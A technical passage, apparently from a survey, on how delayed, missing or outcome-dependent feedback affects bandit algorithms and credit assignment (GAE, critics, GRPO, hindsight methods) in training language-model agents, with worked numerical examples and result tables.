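The number of outstanding results rarely rises far above the mean delay $\mathbb{E}[D]$. With a mean delay of 1,000 rounds, its expected maximum over a million rounds is under 1,265. The extra regret is therefore at most about $K\,\mathbb{E}[D]$ and hardly grows with $T$. The proof assumes that delays are independent of results. Such delays only change the order in which results arrive, so each action's results are still independent draws from the same distribution.

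*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) and *successive elimination* do about equally well without delay, but delay can hurt UCB much more. UCB adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's observed average and always pulls the arm with the highest total. Successive elimination pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its upper bound falls below another arm's lower bound. Lancewicki and colleagues prove that with $K$ arms and a delay of $d$ rounds on every result, UCB can lose an amount proportional to $Kd$, while successive elimination loses only about $d$ on top of the ordinary regret.

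Successive elimination can handle long delays better than UCB because, with a delay of $d$ rounds, UCB can pull one promising arm for $d$ rounds before the first results show that it is poor, and then do the same with the next. Successive elimination waits for results from all the arms at once. To collect 100 results from each of 20 arms with a delay of 1,000 rounds, it needs about 20 × 100 + 1,000 = 3,000 rounds, whereas UCB may need 20 × (100 + 1,000) = 22,000. In Lancewicki and colleagues' simulations with 20 arms, UCB did better without delay, and successive elimination overtook it at a delay of about 200 rounds.

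The mean delay is also a poor measure of the cost, because a few extremely late results can make it enormous. Let $d(q)$ be the number of rounds within which a share $q$ of results arrives. Lancewicki and colleagues bound the regret of successive elimination, up to constants, by

$$\min_q\left\{\frac{\text{ordinary regret}}{q} + d(q)\right\}.$$

To see why, suppose the learner ignores every result that takes longer than $d(q)$. It then needs $1/q$ times as many pulls to see the same number of results, but it never waits longer than $d(q)$. If half the results arrive within 10 rounds and the other half after a million, the mean delay is about 500,000 rounds, yet the bound is about twice the ordinary regret plus 10. The algorithm doesn't need to know $q$, since the bound holds for every value. However, ignoring late results is harmless only because the early ones are a fair sample of all results.

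### When silence could mean "no" or "not yet"

In the bandits above, the learner receives reports of both successes and failures. Vernade and colleagues study the advertiser's problem, in which only conversions are reported. Like Chapelle, they separate whether a case converts from when it converts, but they assume that all arms share one delay distribution and that the learner knows it.

Let $\tau_s$ be the chance that a conversion, if there is going to be one, has appeared $s$ rounds after the action, and let $m$ be the length of the observation window. The corrected estimate of arm $k$'s conversion rate is

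$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{\text{conversions observed from arm } k}{\sum_{\text{pulls of } k} \tau_{\min(\text{age},\,m)}}.$$

The denominator of the estimate weights each pull by the probability that its result would have been seen by now. Suppose an arm has 1,000 pulls. The window has closed for 600 of them, which each have a weight of $\tau_m = 0.5$, and the other 400 are recent, with an average weight of 0.2. The denominator is then 600 × 0.5 + 400 × 0.2 = 380. If 19 conversions have appeared, the estimated conversion rate is 19/380 = 5%, while dividing by all 1,000 pulls would give 1.9%.

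The correction removes the bias but can't bring back the information in conversions that never appear. Vernade and colleagues prove that, over a long run, any algorithm that does well on all such problems must pull a worse arm with conversion rate $\theta_k$ at least about

$$\frac{\log T}{\mathrm{kl}(\tau_m\theta_k,\ \tau_m\theta^*)}$$

times. Here $\theta^*$ is the best arm's rate, and $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ measures how much evidence one observation gives that the rate is $p$ and not $q$. The problem is as hard as an ordinary bandit with every conversion rate multiplied by $\tau_m$. The table works this out for two arms that convert at 5% and 4%. All figures are multiples of $\log T$.

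| Share of conversions ever visible | Pulls of the worse arm | Conversions lost | Visible conversions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 888 | 8.88 | 8.88 |
| 50% | 1,818 | 18.18 | 9.09 |
| 10% | 9,265 | 92.65 | 9.27 |

Over a million rounds, hiding half the conversions raises the minimum number of wasted pulls from about 12,300 to 25,100.

The last column shows regret as Vernade and colleagues define it, which counts only conversions that appear within the window. Hiding 90% of conversions adds almost no regret by this definition. The definition suits an advertiser whose contract excludes late sales, but it is less suitable for an agent because a repair still has value to the user even if nobody confirms it. The third column is therefore the relevant one for agents.

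Vernade and colleagues also write that their lower bound increases with $\tau_m$, but under their formula it decreases. The last column falls from 9.27 to 8.88 as the visible share rises from 10% to 100%. The formula still supports their conclusion that a shorter window makes the problem harder.

The assumption that all arms share one known delay distribution matters more, and *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) drops it. Each arm can have its own unknown distribution, as long as the chance of a delay longer than $m$ rounds is at most $m^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ that the learner knows. A good arm with slow conversions looks bad at first, so the paper's algorithm, PatientBandits, adds an allowance for missing conversions to each arm's upper bound and shrinks that allowance as pulls accumulate.

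If $\alpha$ is at least 1/2, worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does without delay. If $\alpha$ is smaller, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $T^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1/4$, which allows up to 18% of delays to exceed 1,000 rounds, a hundredfold increase in rounds raises worst-case regret about 32-fold instead of tenfold. Manegueu and colleagues count all conversions in the regret, including those the learner never sees.

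### When good and bad results arrive at different speeds

In practice, the delay often depends on how good the result will be, which even those models don't allow for. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of crowdsourcing, where better-paid tasks can take longer to finish. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) describes a verification service that confirms correct and incorrect predictions at different speeds. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) points out that researchers have studied such delays much less than independent ones.

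Early results are then no longer a fair sample, and a worse arm can look better, as in the earlier example of two ways to repair a fault. Lancewicki and colleagues' algorithm, *optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination* (OPSE), therefore starts from the two bounds described earlier, a pessimistic average that counts missing results as 0 and an optimistic one that counts them as 1. To allow for noise, OPSE subtracts $\sqrt{2\log T/m_i}$ from the pessimistic average and adds it to the optimistic one, where $m_i$ is the number of times the arm has been pulled. It drops an arm only when the top of its range lies below the bottom of another's.

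In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 300 unresolved, the two averages were 45% and 75%. With $T$ at a million, the margin is 17 points, so the range runs from 28% to 92%. After 100,000 pulls with the same share unresolved, the margin is less than 2 points, but the 30-point gap between the two averages remains.

The ranges of two arms can be sure to separate only when their missing shares together are smaller than the gap. This is why the regret bound for OPSE contains a very high quantile of the delay:

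$$\text{ordinary regret} + \log K \cdot d(1-\Delta_{\min}/4),$$

up to constants, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. Suppose delays are exponential with a mean of five days. Half the results arrive within 3.5 days, which is the wait that matters when delays are independent of the result. To separate arms 10 points apart, $d(0.975)$ is about 18 days, and for arms 2 points apart, $d(0.995)$ is about 26 days. If 5% of results never arrive, the quantile for a 2-point gap is infinite, and the two ranges may overlap forever.

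Lancewicki and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must lose at least $\frac12\Delta\, d(1-2\Delta)$ on some problem with two arms. For example, suppose that 40% of each arm's pulls bring an immediate success, 40% an immediate failure and 20% a result after $d$ rounds. Half of arm 1's late results are successes, so its true success rate is 50%. Arm 2's late results are either all successes, giving a rate of 60%, or all failures, giving 40%. Until round $d$, the records are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell whether arm 2 is 10 percentage points better or worse than arm 1.

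In a simulation with three arms, Lancewicki and colleagues delayed the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures by 5,000 rounds. OPSE did better than both UCB and standard successive elimination. UCB chose the worse arms more often at first and never made up the loss. Standard successive elimination, which had performed well under independent delays, permanently eliminated the best arm, so its regret grew in every later round.

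If every result arrives eventually, the regret added by delay can still be modest. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) shows that delay adds only about the largest mean delay of any arm to the regret of a slight variant of OPSE. This fits a simple calculation. If a share $\Delta/4$ of results takes longer than $d$ rounds, the mean delay is at least $\Delta d/4$. Waiting $d$ rounds with a regret of $\Delta$ per round therefore adds at most four times the mean delay.

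In a *linear bandit*, each action has $n$ numerical features and the expected loss is a weighted sum of them, so a result from one action also changes the estimates for others. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that delays unrelated to the loss still add a penalty of only about the largest mean delay. If the delay depends on the loss, the penalty rises by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and no algorithm can avoid this, logarithmic factors aside. With 100 features, the penalty is about ten times as large. A language model shares far more between tasks than a linear bandit does between actions, which probably makes it more vulnerable to this kind of error, although the theorem doesn't cover language models.

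Sometimes the delay is itself the loss. In network routing, if a message hasn't arrived after two seconds, its loss is already at least two seconds, which gives the learner information before the message arrives. In bandits with separate arms, the regret added by delay then depends only on the best arm's mean delay. In linear bandits, however, it can be on the order of the longest possible delay, even if the best action's result arrives immediately.

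#### Learning without hearing from the best arm

OPSE has to wait for results from the best arm as well as from the worse ones. If the best arm's successes never appear, that arm's pessimistic average stays near zero and OPSE can't eliminate any arms. Lancewicki and colleagues left open whether an algorithm's performance could depend only on the longest delay among the worse arms.

Han addresses this with an algorithm called Balanced Historical Optimism. It counts every missing result as a success and stores the lowest upper bound each arm has ever had. In each round, it pulls the arm with the fewest pulls so far among those whose bounds are close to the highest. A worse arm drops out of this group as its failures come in. An arm whose results never arrive keeps a perfect score, which is harmless if it is the best arm, since pulling the best arm adds no regret. The algorithm doesn't need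 successes to be reported, so it suits a setting like customer support, where people mostly report failures.

The learner must see some of the worse arms' failures, and Han shows how many. Suppose the share of a worse arm's results that is missing equals $c$ times its gap $\Delta$. Counting the missing results as successes shrinks the visible gap to $(1-c)\Delta$, so the number of pulls needed rises by a factor of $1/(1-c)^2$. If the missing share is half the gap, the learner needs four times as many pulls, and if it is 90% of the gap, a hundred times as many. Han proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth over a long run.

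At $c = 1$, learning which method is better can be impossible. Suppose methods A and B each show 50% successes and 40% failures, and the remaining 10% of results never arrive. A is better by 10 points if all of its missing results are successes and all of B's are failures, and B is better by 10 points if the reverse is true. Any learner sees the same records in both cases, so in at least one of them it loses at least 0.05 per round on average, however long it runs.

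These theorems describe how regret grows, but their constants are too large to predict its size. For two arms 10 points apart, no learner's regret can exceed 100,000 after a million rounds, yet the upper bound for Han's algorithm is over a million and OPSE's is also above 100,000.

### Results that go missing

Missing results do much less damage if their absence is unrelated to the outcome. If each result arrives at once with probability $p$ and otherwise never, the quantile bound gives a regret of about $1/p$ times the ordinary regret. Losing 90% of results at random therefore increases regret about tenfold, but the averages stay correct.

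The probability can also differ between actions, for example because customers reply more often to one kind of message. Guinet, Amin and Jaillet (2023), in *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship*, analyze UCB algorithms in this setting. If the learner sees a result of action $a$ with probability $p_a$, the worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}\,T}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_a \frac{1}{p_a}$$

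takes the place of the number of arms. With four arms, three always visible and one visible 10% of the time, this *effective dimension* is 13, and the bound rises by a factor of $\sqrt{13/4}$, or 1.8. Guinet and colleagues contrast this with delay. A delay with a finite mean usually adds a fixed amount, which matters less and less as $T$ grows, while missing results multiply the regret for as long as the learner runs.

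The learner can avoid part of this loss by choosing which arms to pull while it waits. Standard successive elimination pulls all remaining arms equally often. If the best arm rarely returns results, the algorithm keeps pulling worse arms for which it already has plenty of results. Lancewicki and colleagues' phased version stops pulling an arm once it has enough results for the current phase and continues with the rest. Its regret depends on how often the worse arms return results, but not on how often the best arm does. In a simulation where results appeared for 10% of the best arm's pulls and all pulls of the other nine arms, the phased version had lower regret than the standard one.

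All of this assumes that a success and a failure of the same action are equally likely to be observed. If dissatisfied customers are more likely to leave without replying, the limits Han derives apply instead.

### Pooled results, changing rewards and longer episodes

A company may see only totals, such as complaints per day, without knowing which action caused each one. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) shows that delay still only adds to the regret, provided the learner knows the mean delay or an upper limit on it. The paper's algorithm plays each arm for long stretches, so that most of the rewards arriving during a stretch come from the same arm. After each phase, it plays one arm for a while and discards the rewards that arrive, which keeps late rewards out of the next comparison.

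*Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (Garg and Akash, 2019) covers rewards that arrive in pieces over up to $d$ rounds. If each arm is pulled $k$ times in a row, pieces credited to the wrong arm change an arm's average by at most $d/k$. For example, if rewards spread over 10 rounds and each arm is pulled 1,000 times in a row, the error is at most one percentage point. For agents, this means running each version for much longer than its results take to arrive, which conflicts with shipping a new version every few hours.

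So far, each arm's mean reward has stayed fixed. In an *adversarial* bandit, rewards can change in any way, and regret is measured against the best single arm in hindsight. Delay then adds much more regret, because old results may be a poor guide to current rewards. If $D$ is now the sum of all delays, the best possible regret is on the order of $\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D}$. With 10 arms, a million rounds and a constant delay of 1,000 rounds, the first term is about 3,200 and the second about 32,000. With fixed mean rewards between 0 and 1, the same delay would add at most about 1,000.

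*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that is near-optimal in both stochastic and adversarial settings without knowing which one it faces. It starts with successive elimination but still pulls eliminated arms occasionally. If the results show that the rewards are shifting, it switches to an algorithm for the adversarial setting. The delays can follow any pattern, but they can't depend on the rewards.

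*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies episodes of $H$ steps in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the complete record of each episode arrives late. Its *active updating* method changes the policy whenever new records arrive, while its *lazy updating* method waits until the number of recorded visits to some combination of state, action and step has grown by a set fraction. For lazy updating, the delay adds a regret penalty on the order of $H^2SA$ times the mean delay in episodes, regardless of the number of episodes. In experiments with up to 30 states and mean delays of up to 500 episodes, regret rose in proportion to the mean delay, as the theory predicts, and active updating did best.

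The penalty is additive but can be enormous. In the largest of these small environments, with $H$ and $S$ both 30 and $A$ equal to 2, $H^2SA$ is 54,000. Howson and colleagues expect a smaller factor, $HSA$, if only the rewards are late. That is closer to an agent developer's situation, since the developer has the transcript immediately. For a language model, however, every possible transcript is a different state, so both figures are too large to be useful. The theorem also requires delays to be independent and identically distributed, which excludes cases where bad episodes take longer to report.

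### From arms to language-model agents

These results apply best when a company divides its traffic between a few fixed versions of an agent. The versions are the arms, their success rates stay roughly constant, and the company can keep running a version that looks weak until its delayed results arrive. Training a single model departs from the theory's assumptions in several ways.

A model in training has no fixed arms, because each update can change its behavior on every task. A late result therefore describes an earlier policy, and the guarantee that delay only adds a term to the regret doesn't apply. The adversarial bounds are probably too pessimistic, since successive versions of a model resemble each other. No theorem in this literature covers the case between fixed arms and adversarial rewards.

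The share of missing results is also often larger than the performance gap developers want to detect. Suppose version A succeeds on 80% of tasks and all its failures are observed. Version B succeeds on 78%, but 5 of its 22 failures per hundred tasks are never observed. If missing results are counted as successes, B scores 83% and ranks above A. Han's condition excludes this case because the 5 points of hidden failures exceed the 2-point gap. A developer who wants to detect a 2-point improvement needs to find nearly all the failures of the worse version.

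In the bandit model, the delay may depend on the arm and the reward, but that dependence stays fixed. Training can change it, as in the earlier example of an agent whose failures took longer to surface after an update. Bandit algorithms have no step for detecting such a change.

UCB and related bandit algorithms treat a missing result as uncertainty and keep pulling the arm until there is enough evidence to judge it. The basic forms of PPO and GRPO, described earlier, treat every recorded reward as correct, so they reinforce any silent failure that a developer has recorded as a success.

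Low regret doesn't require accurate value estimates. Han's algorithm can settle on an arm that never reports and score it at 1 forever. If that arm is the best one, the choice is correct even if the arm succeeds only 60% of the time. A critic that learned a value of 1 for the same behavior would be off by 0.4, and PPO would use that value as its baseline.

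## How critics carry a late reward back through an episode

A bandit learner gets a result for each action, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions before a single reward arrives. This delay causes no bias on its own if every episode runs to its natural end and receives a correct reward there. (Episodes that a limit cuts off need different treatment.) *Monte Carlo* methods train on the actual *return* from each step, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. If an action leads to success 60% of the time, the returns after it average 0.6, whether the reward comes 2 steps later or 2,000.

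A longer wait adds noise, because a later mistake can spoil a good early action. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 never exceeds 0.25, so *From Outcomes to Actions* can't be right about such rewards when it describes the variance of the return as growing up to exponentially with the number of steps. The noise grows instead in the *policy gradient*, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. Each episode's gradient is the reward multiplied by a sum of random terms, one per action. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient's variance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the total reward stays between 0 and 1 and each action's term has a bounded average size.

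Replacing part of the real reward with a critic's predictions biases the value estimates. As with success rates, more data reduces the noise but not this bias.

### Where the bias comes from

A *temporal-difference* target consists of the next reward, if there is one, plus the critic's value estimate for the state that follows. For an agent, the state $s_t$ is everything in its context at step $t$. With reward $r_t$ and value estimate $V(s_t)$, the temporal-difference error is

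$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The change in a critic's prediction after an action is an estimate of the action's advantage. If the critic predicts a 50% chance of success before a web search and 80% after it, the search gets an advantage of +0.3, even if the real reward is hundreds of steps away. Chance events later in the episode don't affect this estimate, so it has little noise, but it is only as accurate as the critic.

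Errors in the critic's baseline, $V(s_t)$, cancel out on average. They shift every action's advantage by the same amount, which doesn't change the average gradient because the probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that this holds only if the baseline doesn't depend on which action the model chose. $V(s_{t+1})$ does depend on that choice, so its errors can favor the wrong action.

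Suppose a coding agent can either test an edit before submitting it or submit it immediately, and does each half the time. Tested edits succeed 80% of the time and untested ones 60%, so the true value before the choice is 0.7. The critic estimates this value correctly but predicts 0.65 after a test run and 0.70 after an immediate submission. The temporal-difference errors are then −0.05 for testing and 0 for submitting immediately, so training moves the agent away from testing. With Monte Carlo returns, the average advantages are +0.1 for testing and −0.1 for submitting immediately. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.5 before the choice, they would be +0.3 and +0.1, which still favors testing by 0.2. More episodes would not correct the temporal-difference errors unless the critic also improved.

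### How much of the final reward reaches the first step

PPO usually computes advantages by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up the current and later temporal-difference errors:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. (The full formula also discounts later rewards, but agent training typically leaves this out.) At $\lambda = 0$, only the next value estimate counts. At $\lambda = 1$, all the later value estimates cancel, which leaves the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. When $\lambda$ is in between, an action $d$ steps before the last one receives the actual return weighted by $\lambda^d$, and later value estimates supply the rest.

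At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is about a half after 14 steps, 0.6% after 100 and 0.0035% after 200. In language-model training, each token usually counts as a step, so 200 steps may be a single paragraph. This decay would be harmless with a perfect critic, whose later estimates would already contain the information from the reward, but when the critic is poor, training at the early steps depends almost entirely on its errors.

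The critic has the same problem if it learns from targets computed with $\lambda = 0.95$. At early steps, it then learns mostly from its own later predictions, so the influence of the final reward moves back through the episode gradually, over many updates. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that this setting, combined with a critic initialized from a reward model, made PPO fail on long reasoning tasks, with much shorter answers and worse performance. The initialization is a problem because a reward model has learned to score finished answers, and a critic has to judge unfinished ones.

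*VAPO* (2025) adopts two remedies from that work. The developer trains the critic alone until its predictions are reasonably accurate before starting to train the policy. The critic's targets also use $\lambda = 1$, so it learns to predict the actual final reward from every step, while the policy's advantages can use a smaller $\lambda$ to limit noise.

VAPO also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the episode:

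$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

The actual return then keeps a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first step, however long the episode is. The table shows the values of $\alpha$ that Wei and colleagues tested.

| $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ for 200 steps | $\lambda$ for 10,000 steps | Weight of the actual return at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.000045 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9998 | 0.14 |
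| 1.5 | 0.997 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

### When a critic is worth its cost

GRPO has no critic and therefore no bootstrapping bias, but its advantage estimates are noisier. Wei and colleagues compared it with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy update rule, so the runs compared their ways of computing advantages. All rewards came at the end of the episode.

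The runs covered three settings. In the control tasks, small networks learned to balance a pendulum or to move a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, forward in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. In the math setting, a model with 3 billion parameters answered problems in a single turn of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal setting, a model with 4 billion parameters ran commands for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and its reward depended on hidden tests of the computer's final state. Batches ranged from 4 to 65,536 episodes per update.

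Wei and colleagues describe each method by two numbers. Its *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, so 1 means exactly the right direction. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of its gradient relative to the squared length of the average gradient. The expected cosine between the gradient from a batch of $B$ episodes and the true gradient is then approximately

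$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the cosine above the alignment $c$. On HalfCheetah with 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale was about 4,000. If its alignment is 1, the formula gives a cosine of 0.45 for a batch of 1,024 and 0.97 for 65,536. Suppose PPO's critic lowers the noise scale to 1,000 but also lowers the alignment to 0.8. PPO's cosines at those batch sizes are then 0.57 and 0.79, and GRPO's cosine exceeds PPO's once the batch is larger than about 4,400. If PPO's alignment were 0.98 instead, that threshold would be about 72,000.

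Measurements on control tasks fit this account. Wei and colleagues estimated the two numbers from the largest batches and used them to predict the cosine for smaller batches, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on the pendulum. Lengthening episodes from 5 to 200 steps raised GRPO's noise scale from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on the pendulum. With heavy bootstrapping ($\alpha = 0.1$), PPO's alignment on HalfCheetah worsened as training went on.

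The table shows the batch size at which GRPO starts to lead PPO. Where the two end in a tie, it shows the batch size at which PPO stops leading. A lead is a difference of more than two standard errors.

| Task | PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
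| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Math | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
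| Terminal | – | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

GRPO generally catches up later when episodes are longer, and lighter bootstrapping usually delays it further or prevents it from catching up. For terminal agents, the untrained model averaged 18.0% across two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
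| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

Each terminal result comes from one training run. The standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points come from testing the same trained model eight times, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. PPO's lead at the two smaller batch sizes is probably real, since all four PPO runs beat the GRPO run with the same batch size by 2.9 to 5.9 points. The order of the two PPO variants is much less certain.

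PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 using about a quarter of the computation, 91 GPU-hours against 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining shared by all the PPO runs, but even including all of it, PPO used less than half as much computation as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO reached similar scores with 18–29% less computation.

A critic helped most when batches were small, as they often will be for a developer who waits days for each outcome. However, the critics in these language-model experiments also saw information hidden from the policy, such as the grading tests and the correct final state. For most customer requests, no one has that information. In math, a critic without it gave accuracy within 0.9 points of a critic with it, but Wei and colleagues don't report this comparison for terminal agents.

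### One baseline for a whole episode

In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Bootstrapping therefore added almost nothing to a baseline that changes from step to step. GRPO uses the group's average reward as a fixed baseline, which estimates only the chance of success at the start of the task.

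Suppose an episode starts with a 50% chance of success, which rises to 90% after a good search and falls to 10% after a bad one. After a good search, GRPO gives later actions an advantage of +0.5 if the episode succeeds and −0.5 if it fails (before dividing by the standard deviation), so the mean square is 0.25. With the correct baseline of 0.9, the advantages would be +0.1 and −0.9, with a mean square of 0.09. After a bad search, GRPO's mean square is also 0.25, compared with 0.1 if there were no baseline. *From Outcomes to Actions* proves that the extra gradient variance is proportional to the squared error of the baseline. In its search experiments, this error could grow large as the number of turns increased.

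*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this mismatch as a bias that grows over the turns. The advantage estimate for a single step does have this bias, but the average gradient still points in the right direction, because a baseline that is the same for every action cancels out. The group's average does include the episode's own reward, and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) treats the resulting bias as negligible. Wei and colleagues show that, without division by the standard deviation, including that reward only shortens the average gradient, by 1/16 in a group of 16, without changing its direction.

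In a finite batch, however, the noise can reinforce useless actions. *T2SPO* (2026) gives the example of a redundant search before a successful purchase.

### Assigning credit after the outcome is known

An older approach spreads the final reward over the steps before training on it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a network to predict an episode's return. It then splits the prediction into contributions from each step, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes. A step that raises the predicted return from 0.5 to 0.8 would receive 0.3.

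*Hindsight credit assignment*, which dates from 2019, asks how much more common an action is among episodes with a given outcome. For success, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{state, success})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{state})} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{state, action})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{state})}.$$

Suppose an agent searches the documentation in 20% of all episodes that reach a certain state, but in 30% of those that go on to succeed. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, so if the chance of success from that state is 40%, it is 60% after a search. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of steps between the action and the reward, whereas GAE with $\lambda$ below 1 gives less weight to outcomes that are further away.

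*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit of a hindsight model with a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. The right choice earns 0.02 at the end and the wrong one loses 0.02, but every step before the last adds a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, which gives the return a standard deviation of about 0.7. An agent using returns alone would need about 2,450 episodes of each choice for the difference between their average returns to reach twice its standard error. A perfect hindsight model can ignore the random rewards because they are equally likely after either action.

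In practice, hindsight models have to be learned, and they become outdated whenever the policy changes. Ramesh and colleagues found that conventional critics are still preferable when informative feedback comes soon after an action.

#### Using the language model as the judge

Language-model agents rarely repeat exactly the same action in the same state often enough to count frequencies. HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model gives each action the agent took. It divides each probability by the episode's average, uses the result to scale the reward for that step, and adds the resulting step-level advantage to GRPO's. This computation took 8.3% of training time. On WebShop, a simulated online store, episodes averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under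 GRPO.

However, the ratio in Bayes' rule compares an action with its own usual probability, not with the other actions in the episode. A routine command can be highly probable with or without knowledge of the outcome, so HCAPO may give it too much credit. *RELACE* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the same action with and without the outcome in the prompt, for both failed and successful episodes. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish a useful action from a lucky one.

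#### Baselines that use later information

Information from later in the episode can also improve the baseline. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) describes a 2021 method that conditions value estimates on suitable future events. *Look Back* (2026) builds baselines with a model that uses what was observed in the episode to predict what would have happened after other actions.

Suppose a shopping site is down in half of all episodes. The agent fails all of those and succeeds in 70% of the rest. With a baseline of 0.35 for every episode, the mean squared advantage is 0.23. A baseline of 0 during outages and 0.7 otherwise reduces it to 0.105. This adds no bias because the agent's action doesn't cause the outage. A baseline that used the final reward would make every advantage zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

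A more accurate baseline may still bring little practical gain. In Wei and colleagues' math runs, a critic with access to the solution explained 97% of the variance in outcomes at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic, but training with either one led to nearly the same accuracy.

### Credit from too few episodes

GiGPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, looks for states that several attempts at a task share and compares what happened after each action taken there. This gives each step its own baseline without a critic, but the baseline is often computed from very few examples. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state that eight attempts reached. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded, while the other took action B and succeeded.

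GiGPO subtracts the average success rate of 0.875 from each outcome and divides by the standard deviation of 0.33, so each success gets a step-level advantage of +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Action B therefore gets +0.38, while A averages −0.05. Training moves toward B after a single successful try, although an action that works only half the time would succeed on its first try half the time. States with such uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% of shared states during training, because a better policy repeats its preferred actions and tries others only occasionally.

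The ECPO method makes two corrections. It moves each action's success rate toward the state's average, as if each action had two more tries with average results. This lowers B from 100% to 92% and leaves A at 86%. ECPO also multiplies the step-level credit by the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains, which is about 2% here.

In this example, the second correction has nearly all the effect. ECPO rescales the adjusted success rates to a standard size, which would give B an advantage of +1.34, but the 2% weight reduces this to +0.03 (ignoring a minimum weight that ECPO sets for some states). Both corrections helped across whole training runs. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 87.5% of the time with GiGPO, 89.8% with the first correction alone, 89.6% with the second alone and 92.7% with both.

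The table compares success rates for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, averaged over three training runs for most methods.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| ECPO | 92.7% | 71.9% | 91.9% | 74.7% |

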